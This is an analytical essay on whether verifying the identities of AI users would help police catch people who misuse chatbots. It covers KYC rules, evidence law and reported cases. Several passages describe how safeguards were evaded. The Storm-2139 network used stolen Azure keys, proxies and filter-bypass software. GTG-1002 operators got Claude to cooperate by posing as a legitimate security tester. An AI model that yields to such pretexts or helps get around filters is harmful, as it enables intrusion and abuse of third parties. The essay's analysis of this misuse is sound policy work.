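Imagine a company that uses OpenAI's API to run a customer-service chatbot. A director shows her passport, and the company becomes a verified organization. Forty employees can use its API key. 20,000 members of the public type messages into the chatbot, and one of them gets it to write extortion letters.

OpenAI can see that the requests came through the company's key. It has the director's passport, but she didn't write the letters and may not know who did. Only the company can trace them further, and it may have nothing more than an email address. If OpenAI bans the company, it cuts off 20,000 people because of one, and the extortionist can find another chatbot.

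When the programme launched, an analyst described it to IT Brew as "individual organization verification—not individual user verification". OpenAI encourages developers in its guidance to know their own customers, but this doesn't guarantee that a developer has checked anyone.

The gap exists even in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. A freelance researcher has to show an ID and register a hardware key, but OpenAI may instead verify a large company as a whole through a separate process. Under the contract terms for that access, OpenAI can make customers (other than some government bodies) cover the cost of third-party claims if someone uses their approved credentials in breach of the terms. This gives a bank or a large security firm a strong financial reason to keep track of its staff, but it is much less of a threat to a shell company with no assets.

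OpenAI acknowledges that it has less direct visibility of the user and the purpose of a request when the request comes through another company's platform. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may therefore limit access to its more permissive cyber models in such cases.

One remedy would be for each business customer to attach a permanent code, unique to each end user, to that user's requests. The provider could then block one code without cutting off the whole company, and police could ask the company whose code it was. But the company would have to know who its users were and be honest, since a dishonest reseller could give the same person a new code every day.

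### Rules that have taken effect

China has the broadest identity rules. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing services such as messaging or online publishing. Rules on "deep synthesis", which took effect in January 2023 and cover AI-generated text, images and sound, require providers to verify their users' identities. Providers can use a mobile phone number, an identity card number or a national online identity service, and they may not let unverified users publish through the service.

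A phone number is enough to trace a user because Chinese mobile operators have to identify the people who buy SIM cards. The chatbot company doesn't need to keep a copy of the user's ID, since the operator can connect the number to a name.

The United States has no comparable federal duty. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law. But for a short time in 2026, the US government imposed an order that Anthropic couldn't follow without knowing who its users were.

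On 12 June the US government told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Mitchell explains in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (2026). The government lifted the controls at the end of the month, after what Fortune (2026) describes as two weeks of work with the company. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

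This episode does not appear to be why Anthropic put ID checks in its privacy policy. PPC Land (2026) reports that Anthropic published the new policy on 8 June, four days before the order, and The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* quotes an Anthropic engineer who called the policy "unrelated" to the release of the two models.

Those ID checks would not have been enough to comply either. Anthropic accepts driving licences, which don't establish nationality because foreigners who live in the US can hold them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also warned that such an order could extend to foreign employees and contractors who reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or AI agents. Anthropic would have needed its business customers to know the nationality of everyone who reached the model through their API keys.

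### Proposals

The best-known American proposals concern computing power. In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim published *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. It proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models, keep records on them and report high-risk ones. Egan and Heim argued that this would give officials early warning of worrying advances and close a loophole that let foreign companies rent chips that US export controls barred them from buying. A cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, which is easier than recalling a chip after it is sold.

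Egan and Heim deliberately set out to spare small customers, with a threshold that would change as technology advanced.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later, and President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting requirement. The proposal doesn't bind anyone today, but Trump's administration could still finalise the identity requirement, because it rests on an older order that he signed in January 2021.

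Neither plan would have required OpenAI or Anthropic to identify the people who chat with their models. The draft federal bill that Anthropic has been showing to US lawmakers doesn't seem to require this either, since CNA's account of it mentions no duty to verify users. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models and submit to independent evaluation, and a judge could halt a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

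The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects calls for such a duty to become more frequent and opposes them. Its paper *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* accepts that KYC may make sense in narrow cases, such as early access to state-of-the-art systems for use in critical areas. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme is fairly close to that. Cato objects to wider rules partly because nobody can define the risky transactions. US banks have to report every cash transaction above $10,000, and any clerk can apply that test. No similar line separates dangerous cybersecurity work from routine work. Cato predicts that regulators would cover too much and that companies would avoid useful security research to escape scrutiny.

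Cato also wants the government to try other measures first, including higher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity. The first two still depend on identifying who used the account. There is a better case for trying stronger cybersecurity first, because it reduces the damage from an attack even if nobody identifies the attacker.

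## How have people who misused AI been caught so far?

In the cases below, police and companies identified sixteen living suspects, apparently without any AI company having checked their ID. One suspect had phoned the emergency services himself, and another had told an undercover agent what he typed into ChatGPT. Investigators can therefore sometimes find people without such checks. But many of these suspects are accused of crimes in the physical world, where police have plenty of other evidence. Investigators have mostly had less success when everything happened online.

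AI records occasionally lead police to someone they didn't know about. More often, police already have a suspect and use the chats as evidence, so a verified name on the account adds little to what they know.

### Suspects the police already had

Prosecutors accuse Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting a brush fire above Los Angeles on 1 January 2025. They say it smouldered underground for a week before high winds revived it as the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people. Rinderknecht has pleaded not guilty.

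Investigators didn't need OpenAI to find the Palisades Fire suspect. His defence told jurors that he had called 911 just after midnight as a "concerned citizen", according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Accused of $37 Billion LA Fire Is Innocent, His Lawyer Says* (2026). By 24 January agents had a search warrant for his apartment and interviewed him there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palisades Fire Suspect Lied in Interview, ATF Agent Says* (2026).

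The ChatGPT evidence was about the suspect's state of mind and his behaviour after the fire. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026) covers testimony that, months before the fire, he repeatedly asked for pictures of a city in flames and swore at the chatbot when it responded that the scene was too violent. An agent also testified that the suspect asked how to delete all his video messages from iCloud shortly after investigators served a search warrant, according to *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026) from MCAC, a Maryland centre that shares intelligence between police forces. Investigators could have obtained these chats from his phone, which they had examined, or from OpenAI.

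TechSpot (2026) reports that in another prompt he asked whether he could be held responsible for a fire caused by his fallen cigarette. This is limited evidence. Prosecutors say he used a barbecue lighter, so by their account the cigarette was at most a cover story. A juror could also read the question as coming from someone worried about an accident he had caused.

Ten of the 12 jurors sided with the defence, according to Claims Journal (2026). The judge set a retrial for 19 October 2026 and ordered Rinderknecht jailed until then. Verifying his ChatGPT account wouldn't have helped the prosecution much, because the jury had to decide whether he lit the fire. It's also doubtful that he misused AI, since asking for a picture of a burning city isn't arson and nobody has suggested that ChatGPT helped him start the fire.

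The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit that blames OpenAI for several killings, makes accusations that are closer to real misuse. It alleges that Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that ChatGPT explained how to operate his handgun minutes before he shot two people dead in April 2025. Police shot and arrested him on campus. eWeek's *Florida AG’s OpenAI Probe Expands Beyond FSU Shooting Claims*, which still called him the accused gunman in 2026, reports that prosecutors have confirmed that relevant ChatGPT records exist.

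Florida also alleges that Hisham Abugharbieh asked ChatGPT how to dispose of bodies and change a car's identification number, in connection with the deaths of two University of South Florida graduate students. It cites press coverage of Darron Lee, a former American football player suspected of stabbing his girlfriend to death, who reportedly asked whether puncture wounds could come from a slip and fall. Detectives normally begin a murder investigation with the people around the victim, whether or not any of them uses a chatbot. The chats may help show planning or a cover-up, but they become evidence after police have a suspect.

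Others on Florida's list died before anyone could charge them. Matthew Livelsberger used ChatGPT before he blew up a vehicle outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and Stein-Erik Soelberg talked to ChatGPT for months before he killed his mother. Both men killed themselves, as did the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

Tokyo police reportedly first arrested Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki, over a SIM card that he allegedly obtained with a false ID, so he seems to have already fooled one company that checked identities. On his computer, they found ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, which he had written with help from free chatbots. In October 2024 a Tokyo court gave him a three-year prison sentence, suspended for four years.

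Four months later, Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 on suspicion of breaking into the systems of Rakuten Mobile, a phone company. The boys had allegedly written a program with ChatGPT's help, used it to log in as existing customers, taken out extra phone lines in those customers' names and sold the lines. OpenAI introduced ID checks for API customers only two months after the arrests, and it still doesn't check most ChatGPT users, so the police are very unlikely to have found the boys through an ID they had shown to OpenAI.

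### Suspects found through AI records

In the clearest example of an AI company leading police to someone, OpenAI reported a Brazilian farmer to the FBI. His ordinary account data was apparently enough to find him.

A case that became public through a search warrant in October 2025 is harder to classify. According to heise online's *Precedent*, US investigators had been looking since 2019 for the person running at least 15 dark-web forums, some of which contained child sexual abuse material. *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant* (Brewster, 2025) reports that they had little success until the suspect's use of ChatGPT gave them a possible lead.

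*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes a case in which an administrator of online forums, while chatting with an undercover agent, revealed some of his ChatGPT prompts and the answers he got. The government then asked OpenAI for information on the matching account, including the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations.

A search like this could easily match innocent people if it relied on a short prompt, since thousands of users might have typed the same question. Long answers are much more distinctive because a chatbot's wording is partly random, so two people who ask the same thing rarely get several identical paragraphs. Pfefferkorn considers a false match highly unlikely here because the account had to contain one specific prompt and two specific long responses.

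OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The authorities have since arrested a suspect, but it isn't clear that the spreadsheet identified him. heise online credits ChatGPT data in its headline, while Pfefferkorn mentions the arrest without saying what led to it. The undercover chats could just as easily have identified him, since he was willing to discuss his own habits with a stranger.

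The prompts seem to have had nothing to do with his alleged crimes, as Gizmodo notes, so OpenAI had no reason to flag them and better detection of misuse wouldn't have caught him. An ID check might have, because investigators had spent six years without knowing his name, and they could have used the warrant to get it if he had shown OpenAI his own passport. But he might also have stopped using ChatGPT as soon as OpenAI asked for ID.

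### Suing people whose names nobody knows

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten AI misusers in a federal court in Virginia before it knew who they were. US courts allow a company to sue unidentified "John Does" and then use the lawsuit to find out their names, for example by demanding records from other companies. Microsoft calls the group's network Storm-2139.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the network got hold of API keys belonging to legitimate customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Some members allegedly ran "reverse proxies", servers that accepted other people's requests and passed them on to Azure with a stolen key attached. The complaint says users then used software designed to get past Microsoft's filters to generate thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

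With this arrangement, requests reach Azure with a paying customer's key and a proxy's internet address, neither of which belongs to the person who typed the prompt.

Microsoft already required Azure customers to provide an accurate name, location and contact details, and it offered OpenAI's models only to customers who met its eligibility criteria. Stricter checks, such as scanning every customer's passport, would have given Microsoft better information about the companies whose keys had been stolen, but not about the people using the stolen keys.

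The lawsuit itself seems to have brought out some information. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the network relied on, and when the legal filings became public in January 2025, members began guessing who the Does were. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reproduces a forum post claiming that one developer, "Fiz", had leaked a real first name on two code-hosting sites. Another post linked to a LinkedIn profile. Some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other, and others posted the lawyers' photographs and personal information.

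In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, who it believes live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid disrupting possible criminal investigations. Microsoft says it identified them through "investigation and discovery" but doesn't explain which evidence identified each person, so the members' quarrels may have helped less in identifying them than its account suggests.

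It was less successful at identifying the people who used the service. The complaint gives only an online alias for four of them and only a likely country of residence for three others (Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark).

Identifying someone also didn't mean a court could hold them accountable. Microsoft argues that a Virginia court has jurisdiction over people on other continents because they used .org and .net web addresses, and the organisations that manage those addresses are in Reston, Virginia. A judge may accept this argument, but an American court order is hard to enforce against someone in Iran.

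Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its cases with entries up to June 2026, mentions no arrest or judgment against Storm-2139. There had probably been none, because Microsoft does mention such outcomes in other cases. For example, Nigerian police made arrests three months after Microsoft seized websites belonging to the phishing service RaccoonO365. An Egyptian court sentenced members of another phishing group to two to three years in prison about 15 months after a similar seizure. Suing anonymous criminals can therefore lead to prison sentences, at least where local authorities are willing to act.

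### Closed accounts and no names

AI companies publish reports on the misuse they find, but these usually don't describe anyone being brought to court. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts and gave technical details of the attack to the authorities, but its report didn't name a suspect.

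That November, Anthropic reported a spying campaign it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had used Claude Code to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them, with Claude doing most of the technical work. Anthropic again banned the accounts, warned the victims and contacted the authorities.

The operators had got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for a legitimate security company testing its clients' defences. A chatbot can't verify this claim from the conversation alone, but a provider can check it before granting access, as OpenAI does for its more permissive cyber models. An ID check could therefore have made the attack harder, even if it never led to an arrest. But a spy agency is unusually well placed to set up a convincing fake company.

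OpenAI closed the accounts of the two groups mentioned earlier, the scam network apparently in Cambodia and the influence operation of likely Russian origin, and published only a probable location for each. In all four cases, the only penalty OpenAI disclosed for the people responsible was the loss of their accounts.

Four cases are too few to show how often this happens. They may also give too bleak a picture, since criminal investigations take years, police may not tell the AI company the outcome, and a company may withhold a suspect's name even when it knows it. But the totals are not encouraging either. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 but did not say how many of their owners anyone had identified or charged.

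### How far each case got

The table uses the five steps from detection to conviction. The fourth column counts any contact between the police and the AI company, whoever started it.

| Case | Detected? | Person identified? | Police and provider in contact? | Within legal reach? | Convicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades fire | Yes, by police | Yes, he had called 911 | Unclear, chats may have come from his phone | Yes | No, the first jury didn't agree |
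| Florida State University shooting | Only after the attack | Yes, at the scene | Prosecutors have ChatGPT records; source unclear | Yes | Not when Florida sued OpenAI |
| Hayashi's ransomware | Yes, by police | Yes, in a separate case | No sign of it | Yes | Yes, suspended sentence |
| Brazilian farmer | Yes, by OpenAI | Yes, through his account | Yes, OpenAI reported him | Yes | No, he denies guilt |
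| Dark-web forums | Yes, by police | Yes, perhaps through ChatGPT data | Yes, police had a warrant | Yes, a suspect is in custody | None reported |
| Storm-2139 | Yes, by Microsoft | Six people, but not most users | Microsoft was preparing referrals | Some of them | None reported |
| Data extortion with Claude | Yes, by Anthropic | No name published | Yes, Anthropic shared technical details | Unknown | None reported |
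| GTG-1002 | Yes, by Anthropic | Only the government behind it | Yes | Probably not | None reported |

Hayashi is the only person in the table with a conviction. He lived in the same country as the police who investigated him, and they had his computer. No AI company seems to have contributed to the investigation.

### Was a missing identity the obstacle?

The sixteen suspects are the six people Microsoft identified, Hayashi, the three boys in the Rakuten case, the Brazilian farmer, the alleged forum administrator, Rinderknecht, Ikner, Abugharbieh and Lee. All of them were identified without identity verification by the AI provider, so such verification is not a precondition for accountability.

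Verification might still expose people who would otherwise get away. Three of the cases above give some idea of when it would.

The first is the search for the forums' administrator, which was held up for years because the police didn't have his name. It's the best example in favour of verification, although it has little to do with AI misuse. Any large company with his verified name and a searchable record of what he wrote could have helped the police identify him, whether it sold chatbots or email.

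The extortionist who used Claude is a more relevant example. If Anthropic couldn't find out who was behind the account, a genuine passport on file could have led to an arrest warrant as well as a technical report. But someone who can break into 17 organisations can probably also steal an account from a customer who has already shown ID, so a check at sign-up would do more to stop careless extortionists than skilled ones.

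In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft did not know who had generated the images, and checking its own customers' identities could not have told it, because the criminals used stolen accounts. To trace the users, Microsoft would have needed records from the proxies, which their operators had good reason not to keep. Preventing the theft of API keys would have been more useful, as would noticing sooner when a customer's key was being used for requests unrelated to the customer's normal business.

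The remaining cases were difficult for reasons other than identification. The Palisades prosecutors have a named defendant but failed to persuade most of the jury that he started the fire. Even if Anthropic had known the names and home addresses of the GTG-1002 operators, China would still have been very unlikely to hand over its own spies. Publishing the names might still help by embarrassing the operators and stopping them from travelling to some countries, but it wouldn't put them on trial.

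Verification looks most useful against offenders who commit the crime entirely online, open the account in person with genuine documents, and live somewhere the police will act. There may be a great many of them. They may include ordinary fraudsters who use a chatbot to write their messages, but none of the prosecutions above involves such a fraudster.

### People who were never identified

Court records understate how often investigators fail to identify someone. A criminal case needs a defendant, so people whom nobody identified rarely appear in one.

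Court files cover only people who were caught, so they cannot show how many others ID checks would have exposed. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse AI and police identify 20 of them without ID checks. All 20 go to court. If checks would have exposed 200 of the other 980, police would have caught 220 people instead of 20. The court files would be the same if checks would have exposed no one else, so a researcher cannot conclude from them that checks are unnecessary.

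Microsoft's lawsuit over Storm-2139 is unusual because it included unidentified users, but it may still have left out nearly all of them. Microsoft sued ten people, while an anonymous email to its lawyers described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. The sender seems to have had a grudge, so the number could be badly wrong, but it would have to be too high by a factor of hundreds for the ten defendants to include most of the users.

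Publicity also skews which cases are known. Reporters write about mass shootings and deadly fires, whose perpetrators the police would probably have identified anyway. AI companies have a reason to publicise foreign spies and unusually inventive criminals, who are harder to arrest than the average fraudster. The published cases may therefore understate how much knowing a user's name would help catch someone who runs small scams from a flat in Manchester or Chicago.

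Police requests to AI companies cover a wider range of crimes. In the first half of 2026, governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests, as well as requests for subscriber records. Only a few of the investigations behind them are public. OpenAI's totals don't separate cases where police already had a suspect from cases where they were looking for one, which is the distinction that matters most for assessing ID checks.

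A provider could estimate how much ID checks would add by taking a random sample of accounts it banned for serious misuse and counting how many it could connect to a real person from payment details, phone numbers and other data it already holds. Checks would add little if it could identify 90% of them, but the case for checks would be much stronger if it could identify only 10%, provided that the users lived where police could reach them. To study what happens after a referral, OpenAI could start with the more than 200 people it referred to the police in the third quarter of 2026 and ask each police force whether it found the person and what happened next.

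## Would a verified identity give prosecutors a case?

A verified name can give the police a suspect sooner, but prosecutors still have to prove that this person typed the prompts and that doing so was part of a crime. A hypothetical fraud case, first without an ID check and then with one, shows how much work remains.

In a hypothetical case, a chatbot user asks for 300 versions of a text message in which a bank tells customers to move their savings to a "safe account". The provider's filter flags the account, and an employee closes it after reading the chats. By then a retired teacher in Ohio has received one of the messages and lost $18,000.

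The Stored Communications Act (SCA), a US law from 1986, limits when online companies may disclose their customers' data, so the provider can't simply hand everything to the police. The Act's emergency exception requires "danger of death or serious physical injury", according to the text on FindLaw, so a loss of $18,000 doesn't qualify. The provider might rely on another exception, such as the user's consent or the protection of its own property. The Act also lets it give account records, but not chats, to a private company. Suppose it warns the bank, which connects the warning with the teacher's complaint and tells the police which account to ask about.

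### From a flagged account to a trial

The user signed up as "John Smith" with a free email address and never paid for anything. Detectives ask the AI company to preserve its records, then subpoena them and get the false name, the email address, login times and IP addresses. A second subpoena, to the email company, produces a recovery phone number. A third, to the phone company, leads them to Mark, a 26-year-old in Cleveland.

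If each reply takes three weeks, it takes nine weeks to find Mark. On the first day, the detectives can ask the AI company to preserve its data, but they can't ask the phone company until they know which one it is, and by then it may have deleted what they need. If Mark used a VPN and a prepaid SIM card, they may never find him.

Once investigators have Mark's name, they get a warrant for the chats, which include the exact message the teacher received. They search his flat, seize his laptop and trace the teacher's money to an account he controls. In his defence, Mark tells the jury that his flatmate used the laptop.

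If the AI company had checked Mark's ID, the first subpoena would have produced his real name and perhaps his address. Detectives could have contacted his bank and phone company after three weeks instead of nine, and a VPN wouldn't have hidden him. The rest of the case would be much the same. The police would still need the same kind of evidence for a warrant, and Mark could still blame his flatmate, although the jury might wonder why the flatmate was using an account that Mark had verified with his own face.

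The check could also mislead the police. If a thief had used Mark's driving licence to open the account, the police would reach Mark six weeks sooner, but he would be innocent.

All of this assumes that somebody has already found the account. If the police had only the text message, they would have to ask AI companies to search everyone's chats for it, and verified names wouldn't make that search easier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), courts have disagreed about whether similar "reverse warrants" for other kinds of data are constitutional.

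### How police obtain names and chats

The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, part of the SCA, sets the rules for police demands. Investigators can get subscriber records with a subpoena, but they need a warrant, which requires probable cause, to get conversations. For other account records, they can get a court order if they have "specific and articulable facts" showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation.

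Passport scans and selfies aren't among the records that the Act makes available by subpoena, so investigators would probably need a court order or a warrant to see them. A subpoena would be enough to get the name that the provider had copied from the passport.

As written, the Act still lets police get some content without a warrant, for example if it is more than 180 days old and they notify the user. They rarely do so, because a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the Constitution requires a warrant for emails. Pfefferkorn (2026) says in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that xAI's policy is vaguer than OpenAI's on this point, because xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

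It isn't certain that the SCA applies to chatbots. It covers services that transmit messages and services that store or process data for their customers, and Pfefferkorn argues that chatbots fit. She notes that courts have accepted for over 20 years that a person visiting a website is sending electronic communications, even though only a computer receives them, and that they have treated search queries as content. She adds that a federal agent cited the SCA when he applied for a warrant for ChatGPT data, though she admits that he may have copied the wording from his usual template. Lawyers on a conference panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* mostly agreed with her but conceded that the Act's outdated definitions could lead a court to decide otherwise.

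A 2024 ruling about social media suggests how that might happen. In a murder case involving Snap and Meta, the California Court of Appeal held that the Act's limits on disclosure don't cover companies that can access and use their customers' data for their own business purposes. An AI company that trains its models on users' chats looks quite similar. If other courts extended this reasoning to chatbots, a provider could voluntarily give the police a fraudster's chats without waiting for an emergency. The case has since gone to the California Supreme Court.

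Even then, the police would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no federal ruling on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. In June the Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they get a phone user's location history from Google, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026). But a chat log isn't location data, as Best Lawyers points out, and *Warshak* is the closer precedent. A careful prosecutor will get a warrant, since a judge may exclude unconstitutionally obtained evidence.

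Users have less protection once the police have the chats. PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Rules AI Chatbot Conversations Can Be Seized as Evidence* (2026) reports a Manhattan ruling that talking to a chatbot doesn't have the legal protection of talking to a lawyer.

### When the victim or the suspect is abroad

Suppose the teacher lives in Lyon instead. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, the French authorities would send a request to the US Justice Department, which would review it and ask an American court to order the AI company to hand over the data. A White House review group estimated in 2013 that such requests took about ten months on average. Without an early request to preserve them, any chats the user had deleted would be gone by then.

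The European Union now has a faster route, the e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026 in every member state except Denmark. A French prosecutor, for example, can send an order directly to a provider's representative in Ireland. The representative must produce the data within 10 days, or within eight hours in an emergency. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 2% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, according to HaystackID's *The Eight-Hour Clock Starts Today*.

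Names are the easiest data to get this way. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Seven days out*, no authority in Ireland has to review a request for subscriber data first. Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence Day One Is Approaching* explains that requests for content and most connection data are limited to sufficiently serious crimes. The crime must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, although some cybercrimes and payment frauds qualify automatically.

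A US company may also be unable to comply with a French order for chats, because the SCA lets it give content to a foreign government only in limited circumstances, such as under a special agreement between the two governments. The Act is much less restrictive about giving a foreign government a user's name, so verifying identities would improve the information that foreign prosecutors can most easily get from US companies.

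However, the Regulation covers only data that a company already holds. Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package* notes that the Regulation doesn't require companies to retain data, so a French prosecutor can't demand a passport scan that the provider never collected. It covers a service that stores or processes users' data only if storage is a defining part of that service. A chatbot that saves every conversation probably qualifies, but a provider could dispute this. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* reports that many governments had not finished the national laws needed to make the system work.

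Once prosecutors have the evidence, they still have to bring the suspect to court. Within the EU, French prosecutors can use a European Arrest Warrant. Elsewhere they usually need an extradition treaty and an act that is a crime in both countries. Russia, China and Brazil generally refuse to extradite their own citizens but can prosecute them at home. Even if they don't prosecute, another country can arrest a named suspect who travels there.

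### The account holder may not be the author

A jury could accept that a defendant opened an account with his own passport and still acquit him, because someone else may have been using it. People share passwords with partners, employees use their employer's account, and a company's customers type into a chatbot that runs on the company's API key.

In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), prosecutors used a page on VK, a Russian social network, to help prove that a man had sent someone a forged birth certificate. The page had his name, his photograph and details of his life. An appeals court overturned his conviction and ordered a new trial because the prosecutors hadn't shown that he created the page, rather than someone else who knew those facts. An ID check at sign-up would have helped show who created the page, but it wouldn't have shown who used it later.

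A verified name is also less reliable on a flagged account than on an ordinary one. Suppose a provider has a million verified users, 500 of whom commit fraud through their own accounts. Thieves take over another 500 accounts and use all of them for fraud. Owners still control 99.95% of accounts, but if the police investigate all 1,000 fraudulent accounts, half of the verified names will belong to innocent people.

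To connect Mark with the prompts, a court would want several of these:

- the chats, or a login to the account, on a phone or laptop that Mark normally uses
- logins from his home or workplace at times when other evidence places him there
- a password, fingerprint or hardware key that only he had
- personal details in the chats, such as a sister's name or a shift pattern at work
- scam messages sent from his phone or computer that match the chatbot's wording
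- the victim's money in an account he controls
- evidence that rules out his flatmate and anyone else with access

Most of this evidence comes from Mark's devices, his bank and the people around him. The AI company can supply login records and chats, but it can't tell who was using the account.

Proving who typed a prompt might not prove intent if an AI agent did the rest. In a fraud case, for example, prosecutors have to show that the defendant meant to deceive somebody. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who accepts an app's offer to speed up their home internet. Three months later the FBI arrives, because AI agents have been using a defence contractor's network. The account holder's identity is known, but they had no idea what the agents were doing.

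### Misuse that isn't a crime

AI companies ban a great deal that the law allows. The position in the United States depends on how far Mark got:

| Stage | What Mark did | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of terms | Asked for scam messages to see whether the chatbot would write them | No crime, but the provider can ban him |
| Preparation | Saved the messages and read about how to send them in bulk | Usually no crime yet, even if he planned to use them |
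| Attempt | Bought a list of phone numbers, built a fake bank website and tried to send the messages | Probably a crime |
| Completed offence | Sent the messages to trick people out of their money | Wire fraud, even if nobody paid |

The line between preparation and attempt is vague. Many American courts ask whether the defendant took a "substantial step" towards the crime, and that step has to support the claim that he meant to commit it. Asking a chatbot for a scam message is weak evidence of intent by itself, because a novelist or a bank's training department might ask for one too.

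Other countries criminalize earlier steps. In England, the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to possess an article for use in fraud, and "article" includes electronic data. If Mark lived in Leeds and saved the messages intending to use them, he could be guilty before he sent any.

Prosecutors can't easily fill the American gap with computer-misuse law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, but his department forbade using it for private purposes. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that, despite his improper motive, he hadn't violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, because he hadn't entered any part of the computer that was off limits to him.

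A ChatGPT user who breaks OpenAI's rules is in a similar position, since they are allowed to use the chatbot but are using it for a forbidden purpose. Someone who uses a stolen API key is not, because they never had permission to use the key.

A banned user who comes back under another name falls somewhere in between. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that a company broke the hacking law by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. Prosecutors could argue that a ban has the same effect as that letter. But in *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court did not decide whether a written rule can put a computer off limits or only a technical barrier can. If a court accepted the prosecutors' argument, ID checks on both accounts would be valuable evidence that the returning user was the person who had received the ban.

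Violence raises the same problem with higher stakes. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911* notes that chatbots may pick up signs of a planned attack before anyone has clearly broken the law. It proposes that trained people review such cases and refer those that involve credible, specific and imminent threats, while providers keep discretion over the rest. A police visit can prevent an attack without leading to a charge, so a verified name and address may be more useful for finding the person than for convicting them.

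### Cases that never start

No US law requires providers to report credible threats of serious violence, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026). Fraud gets even less attention. OpenAI's threshold for calling the police seems meant for violence, so a provider with a similar rule could know Mark's name and still only close his account.

Lawmakers could require more reports. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, examines the US rule that companies must report child abuse images they find but don't have to search for them. Courts have upheld that rule partly because it doesn't require companies to search. He warns that a similar rule for AI misuse might encourage some companies to stop looking.

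De Mello Barreto also considers requiring AI providers to keep records of chats, as banks must keep records for their customers. The Supreme Court upheld the banks' duty in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. With verification alone, a provider could have a copy of Mark's passport but no record of his chats, and a duty to keep records would fix that. But chats reveal far more about people than bank statements do, and he thinks courts might reject a rule that covered everyone's conversations.

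The police also have to choose which cases to pursue. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 859,532 complaints in 2024, or about 2,350 a day. An $18,000 loss is a disaster for the teacher, but a detective may have a hundred similar cases. The detective is much more likely to take a case that comes with a name and an address in the same state than one that needs three subpoenas to find out whether the suspect is in the country.

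### Would more people behave?

The best argument for verification is probably that it gives police a first lead with little effort. They can then take on cases they would otherwise drop, and they know whose phone and bank records to preserve before those records disappear. Verification may also deter people who have something to lose.

Nagin (2013) reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* and concluded that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. In the invented example from the first section, ID checks raised the chance of punishment from 0.6% to 1.8%. With a two-year sentence, a misuser's expected time in prison would rise from about 4 days to 13. Raising the sentence to six years without ID checks would have the same effect on expected prison time, but if Nagin is right, it would deter fewer people.

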